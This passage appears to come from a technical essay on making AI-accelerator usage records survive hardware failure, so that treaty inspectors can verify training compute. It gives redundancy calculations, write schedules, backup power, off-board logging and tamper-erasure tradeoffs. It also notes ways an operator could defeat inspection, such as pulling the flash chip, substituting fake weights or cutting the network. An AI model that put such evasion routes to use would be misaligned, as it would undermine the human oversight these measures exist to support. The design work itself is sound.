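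An honest operator may have good reason not to hand over a server, because its drives could contain customers' data or an unreleased model. Shavit would let operators remove sensitive parts, such as storage, before sending accelerators to a neutral site. Removing SSDs is reasonable, but removing the flash chip that holds the usage record would defeat the inspection.

The operator has a weaker confidentiality reason to withhold that chip, because it seems to hold only firmware and maintenance data. A laboratory could read it at the operator's site, with both sides keeping a hash of the copy.

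Repairs are another innocent cause of missing records. An operator with a warranty will normally want to return a dead board quickly, and the maker might reinstall its firmware, clear its InfoROM or send back a different board. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published what happens to the recorded running time during a repair. An honest operator could end up with a nearly blank record, or without the original board. The maker's service file should confirm the serial number, the date and the work done.

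The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and approval before any planned transfer of AI chips, which would presumably include returns for repair. That would give an inspector time to copy the record before the board leaves. Without such a rule, it would be unfair to blame an operator for returning a failed board under warranty.

An operator may also try and fail to open an encrypted record. National Law Review's *Rule 37 Refresher Applied to Ransomware Attack* describes a US case in which hackers locked a company's files. The company spent hundreds of hours trying to restore them but couldn't recover anything from before 2016. A special master, appointed to help the court, found no evidence that the data was "lost", because a key or a new technique might still open it. The special master also found no evidence that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. An operator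 whose only key was in a dead die could make a similar argument if it had kept the board.

Some accidental failures leave nothing for a laboratory to find. A flash chip's circuits can fail without a visible mark, and a record still in volatile memory when the power goes off is lost before it reaches the flash. Under the invented figures, an inspector who penalized every operator with an unreadable record would be wrong about 85 percent of the time. A fairer response to an unreadable record would be to sample more of the operator's boards, starting with the others in the same server.

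## How could a usage record be made to outlive its chip?

An unreadable record would be much stronger evidence of concealment if honest failures almost never made records unreadable. Makers of accelerators and servers can influence how often that happens by choosing where to store the record, how often to write it and how many copies to keep. Most of the parts needed are cheap. Some defenses against tampering are a harder problem, because they erase data on purpose and an accident can trigger them.

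### A separate chip that a laboratory can reach

A record stored inside the die is almost impossible to recover once the die fails. A designer can instead store the record in a flash chip elsewhere on the board, away from the power stages and on a supply line that a shorted power stage can't overload. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (2014) requires aircraft makers to mount flight recorders as far toward the tail as practicable, but not where rear engines could crush them.

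A small, separate flash chip costs very little compared with an accelerator, but it is less secure than storage on the die. The wires between the two chips are exposed, so someone with physical access to the board could change the data on its way to storage. Circuits on the main chip would give the best security, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how to build monitoring hardware into accelerators. A signature made inside the die would reveal altered data, but it wouldn't stop someone from cutting the wires to block new entries.

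The record could also be stored in the same server but off the accelerator board. Petrie and Aarne consider two replaceable parts as hosts for monitoring hardware: the network card and a plug-in module that manages some newer servers. Either could keep its copy of the record if an accelerator failed. The network card handles the data that accelerators exchange between servers. The management module is easier to replace but doesn't handle that data, so an operator might be able to feed it false readings more easily.

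Replaceable parts would also save time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work.

A laboratory also needs a way to read the flash chip while the die is off. The board could have a few spare contacts that power only that chip, with a switch to isolate it from everything else. Honeywell's spare connector served a similar purpose on the EgyptAir data recorder. The contacts should allow reading but not writing, so that an operator can't use them to restore an old copy of the record. Even read-only contacts give an attacker another point of access.

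These contacts would be most useful on sealed equipment. Petrie and Aarne would prefer secure enclosures that nobody can open once they are closed, and suggest including extra accelerators so that the system keeps working after a few fail. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate, about a quarter of sealed racks with 72 accelerators would contain at least one dead accelerator after a year. A laboratory would have to break the seal to read a dead accelerator's records unless the contacts led outside the enclosure.

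### What extra copies are worth

In the experiment that heated NAND chips, 0.56 percent of the bits on one moderately worn chip were wrong. At that error rate, the chance that a single 256-bit hash has no wrong bits is

(1 − 0.0056)²⁵⁶ = 0.24, or 24 percent.

Now suppose the chip stores three copies and the laboratory takes the majority value for each bit, as it would with three reads of one copy. If errors are independent, the chance that a bit still comes out wrong is

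3 × 0.0056² × (1 − 0.0056) + 0.0056³ = 0.000094.

The chance that all 256 bits are recovered correctly is then (1 − 0.000094)²⁵⁶, or about 98 percent, when each bit is decided by vote. Looking for one perfect copy would succeed only 56 percent of the time.

A year of hashes in Shavit's example has 9,472 bits, so it needs more protection. Three copies give a 41 percent chance of recovering every bit. Five copies give a 98 percent chance and take up only about 6 kilobytes.

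An error-correcting code needs even less space. With 54 extra bits per hash, a standard code can repair up to six errors, which raises the chance of recovering the hash to 99.8 percent. Storing two extra copies of the hash instead adds 512 bits and gives a slightly lower chance of recovery.

A hash with a couple of wrong bits is still useful. If the operator hands over the original weights, their hash will match the damaged one in about 254 of 256 bits, whereas the hash of an unrelated file would match in about 128. Running totals and encryption keys don't tolerate such errors, so they need the protection more.

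All these figures assume that errors are independent, but copies in one chip share its heat and wear, and one surge can make all of them unreadable. Suppose that 1 percent of board failures destroy every flash chip on the board, and that in the other failures each chip independently has a 4 percent chance of being destroyed. With one chip, about 5 percent of failures leave no readable record. A second chip reduces this to 1.2 percent, but adding more chips to the same board can't reduce it below 1 percent.

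Ships carry several copies of their voyage data, suited to different accidents. *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012), from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, calls for one copy fixed to the ship, one that floats free and one for long-term storage. Investigators must be able to recover the data from any one of them. The fixed and floating copies keep at least 48 hours of data and the long-term copy keeps at least 30 days, according to Maritime Professional's *Revised VDR Standards Commence July 2014*.

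### The work since the last write

An accelerator that saves its record on a fixed schedule loses, on average, half an interval of data when it fails. For a counter saved every hour, that is 30 minutes, or at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations on an H100.

Random snapshots leave a longer gap. At Shavit's example rate of 0.1 a day, snapshots are 10 days apart on average, and the last snapshot before a failure is also 10 days old on average. It would average 5 days old if the snapshots were evenly spaced. Random intervals vary in length, and a failure is more likely to fall in a long one. The interval that contains the failure averages 20 days, and the failure comes, on average, halfway through it. In one case in ten, the last snapshot would be more than 23 days old.

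A failure during the counter's gap loses a measurement that was in volatile memory, whereas a failure between snapshots loses no hash because none had been computed. Shavit's sampling formula already allows for boards without a recent hash, so a failure between snapshots leaves the inspector no worse off, provided the chip saves each hash as soon as it computes it.

More frequent snapshots would shorten the gap but slow down training. Shavit notes that all the chips in a synchronized training run may have to wait while one of them takes a snapshot. Suppose each snapshot takes two seconds. A run on 10,000 accelerators would have about 1,000 snapshots a day and lose 33 minutes, or 2.3 percent of its time. One snapshot per accelerator per day would take up 23 percent. A central server could instead order snapshots less often, but the operator might then swap in fake weights before passing on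 the order.

Updating a counter frequently wears out the flash that stores it. The chip can avoid most of this wear by adding new entries instead of overwriting the old one. A 64-kilobyte block holds 4,096 entries of 16 bytes, each with the total, an update number and a checksum. With one entry a minute, the chip would erase the block once every 2.8 days. At the usual rating of 100,000 erase cycles, the block would last almost 800 years, or about 110 years if each entry also had a 96-byte signature.

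Alternating between two such blocks would also remove the vulnerable moment between erasing and writing, because one would always hold a recent history while the chip erased the other.

### Power for one last write

A capacitor can supply enough energy to record even the last minute of use after the power fails. Suppose writing one entry takes 3 milliseconds and draws 20 milliamperes at 3.3 volts, which is typical of a small NOR chip. The write then uses about 0.2 millijoules. A 110-microfarad capacitor, an ordinary and cheap part, releases that much as it drains from 3.3 to 2.7 volts.

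This works only if the reserve powers just the counter and the flash chip. A die drawing 700 watts would use about 10,000 times as much energy as those two parts in the same 3 milliseconds. The flash also needs blank space ready for the entry, because erasing a block can take a second or more and use hundreds of times as much energy as writing the entry.

The circuit that makes the last copy should not depend on the accelerator's main firmware. If that firmware freezes, the latest count may stay in SRAM until someone cuts the power, and the circuit then has to save it. The backup capacitors lose capacitance with age, so the board should test them every time it starts.

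Recorders in vehicles have much larger power reserves. Curtiss-Wright's *Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023) describes one manufacturer's recorder that can keep working through a 200-millisecond power interruption. The Federal Aviation Administration also requires a separate power source that runs the cockpit voice recorder and its microphone for about ten minutes. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, still lists this requirement for helicopters. The recorder needs those minutes because the crew may keep talking after the power fails, whereas an accelerator has nothing more to record once it loses power.

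### A copy that leaves the board

Storing the record on a server that the inspector trusts can protect it from almost anything that happens to the board. The table compares this option with a flash chip on the board.

| Event | Flash chip on the board | Server that must acknowledge each record |
|---|---|---|
| The die, a power stage or a connector fails | The record survives, but a laboratory may have to read the chip | The record survives, and the inspector doesn't need the board |
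| A surge or fire reaches the flash chip | The record may be lost | The record survives |
| Fire destroys the data center | Every board's record may be lost | The records survive if the server is elsewhere |
| The operator loses the board or restores an old copy | The record is missing or out of date | The server has everything up to the last acknowledgment |
| The network fails | Recording continues | No record is lost, but the accelerator has to wait |
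| The server fails | The record is unaffected | Records are lost unless the server has a backup |

Waiting for the server could waste a lot of computing time. In a run on 10,000 accelerators, some chip would take a snapshot about every 86 seconds. A five-minute network outage would have a 97 percent chance of stopping at least one chip, which would stop the whole run if the chips are synchronized. To avoid this, a designer could let each chip continue for a day on hashes stored in its own flash. An operator who deliberately cut the network could then hide at most a day of work per board.

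Some data centers may not allow a connection to an outside server. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), developed with staff from AI laboratories, sets out draft rules for protecting frontier AI from the most capable state hackers. Under these rules, the network on which a company develops and trains its most sensitive models would have no connection to outside networks. The companies doing the largest training runs, which would interest an inspector most, might therefore be the least able to report to an outside server.

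Usage records would add up to little data. If 100,000 accelerators each sent 0.1 records a day, with a 32-byte hash and a 96-byte signature in each record, the total would be about 1.3 megabytes a day. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take more than 2,000 years. An operator could reasonably make an exception for such a small flow, but the draft forbids any external connection.

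An isolated data center could keep each record on the board and copy it to a server inside the isolated network. The draft allows that network to cover several sites joined by encrypted links, so the server could be in another building. An inspector would have to visit to collect the records, and would need seals or cameras to trust a server on the operator's premises.

### When tamper protection erases the keys

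An enclosure that detects tampering can protect secrets by erasing them, but it may not distinguish an attack from an accident. Petrie and Aarne's list of possible sensors includes ones for temperature, rapid temperature changes and voltage glitches. A failed cooling pump or a shorted power stage could set off all three. If the enclosure then erased the only key to an encrypted usage record, nobody could decrypt the record, even with the flash chip intact.

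A dead board could also erase its keys before it reaches a laboratory. Its tamper sensors may need a battery to keep working when the accelerator is off, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest treating a complete loss of power like tampering. They also suggest using a capacitor to trigger the tamper response when the battery is nearly empty. An inspector would therefore need to know how long the battery lasts and how to recharge it safely.

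False alarms would add to the losses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate per chip could disrupt a large cluster. If one accelerator in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, an operator with 100,000 of them would lose the keys on 100 boards a year, on top of about 400 genuine failures.

Petrie and Aarne handle this conflict by basing the choice on the enclosure's purpose. If it only has to help verify past use, they think it's enough for tampering to leave visible evidence. It needs to disable the accelerator only if it must also prevent forbidden use in the future. Ansari also argues for making tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. This is the better choice for a record that exists only to be inspected, because the enclosure has no automatic erasure that an accident could trigger.

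*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by contrast, suggests that early systems could wipe their memory, and perhaps their boot ROM (the code they start from), when sensors detect unauthorized access. If the usage record shared a chip with that code, a careless design could erase both. Thiergart and colleagues would require tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted secrets. This protection may include erasing sensitive data, but they leave the details to each organization's risk assessment.

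Petrie and Aarne also want accelerators to send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any that stop sending it. This would show when an accelerator stopped to within the interval between signals, but not whether the cause was tampering or an accidental failure.

A designer can avoid most of the conflict by keeping the usage record outside the part that the enclosure erases. A signed plain-text record would still be usable after the keys were gone. If the record has to be secret, the chip can encrypt it with the inspector's public key. Only the inspector's private key can then decrypt it, so the accelerator's own keys don't need to survive. But anyone who stole the inspector's private key could read every operator's records.

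### Protecting memory from a crash

Aircraft recorders are designed to preserve their data after a crash, unlike an enclosure that erases its keys. US rules require an automatic system that stops the voice recorder and disables its erase functions within ten minutes after a crash. If the recorder has a bulk-erase device, the installation must make an impact unlikely to trigger it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, has also discussed in a letter to the regulator the need to protect recorders from deliberate as well as accidental deactivation.

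An accelerator can't simply copy this rule, because its working memory may contain a model worth stealing. But a usage record needs to contain only hashes and totals, so the enclosure could erase the model and its keys while preventing the record from being erased.

Crash recorders also put their memory in an armored module. The table compares Curtiss-Wright's list of tests for aircraft recorders with one of two alternative sets of tests for US locomotive recorders, from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Criteria for Certification of Crashworthy Event Recorder Memory Module* (2013).

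| Test | Aircraft | Locomotive |
|---|---|---|
| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for 60 minutes | 750 °C for 60 minutes |
| Slow fire | 260 °C for 10 hours | 260 °C for 10 hours |
| Shock | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds | 55 g for 100 milliseconds |
| Crushing force | 22 kilonewtons for 5 minutes | 110 kilonewtons for 5 minutes |
| Liquid | Water pressure at a depth of 6,100 meters | 48 hours in water, fuel or oil, then 10 minutes in firefighting fluid |

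Standards for aircraft recorders vary, and NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* lists only 30 minutes at 1,100 °C. A locomotive module passes a test only if all its stored data survives.

The locomotive tests are probably the better model for a data center, where fire and water are more likely than a violent impact. Two minutes of heating made most pages on moderately worn NAND chips unreadable, so for the memory to survive ten hours, the module's insulation has to keep it far below 260 °C. Insulation is easier for a flash chip, which produces almost no heat, than for an accelerator that has to get rid of up to 1,200 watts.

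An operator could avoid the waste of armoring every board by putting one protected module in each rack and having every board send it a copy of each record. An operator with 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72 would need about 1,400 modules. At Shavit's example rate, ten years of hashes from a whole rack would take up less than a megabyte.
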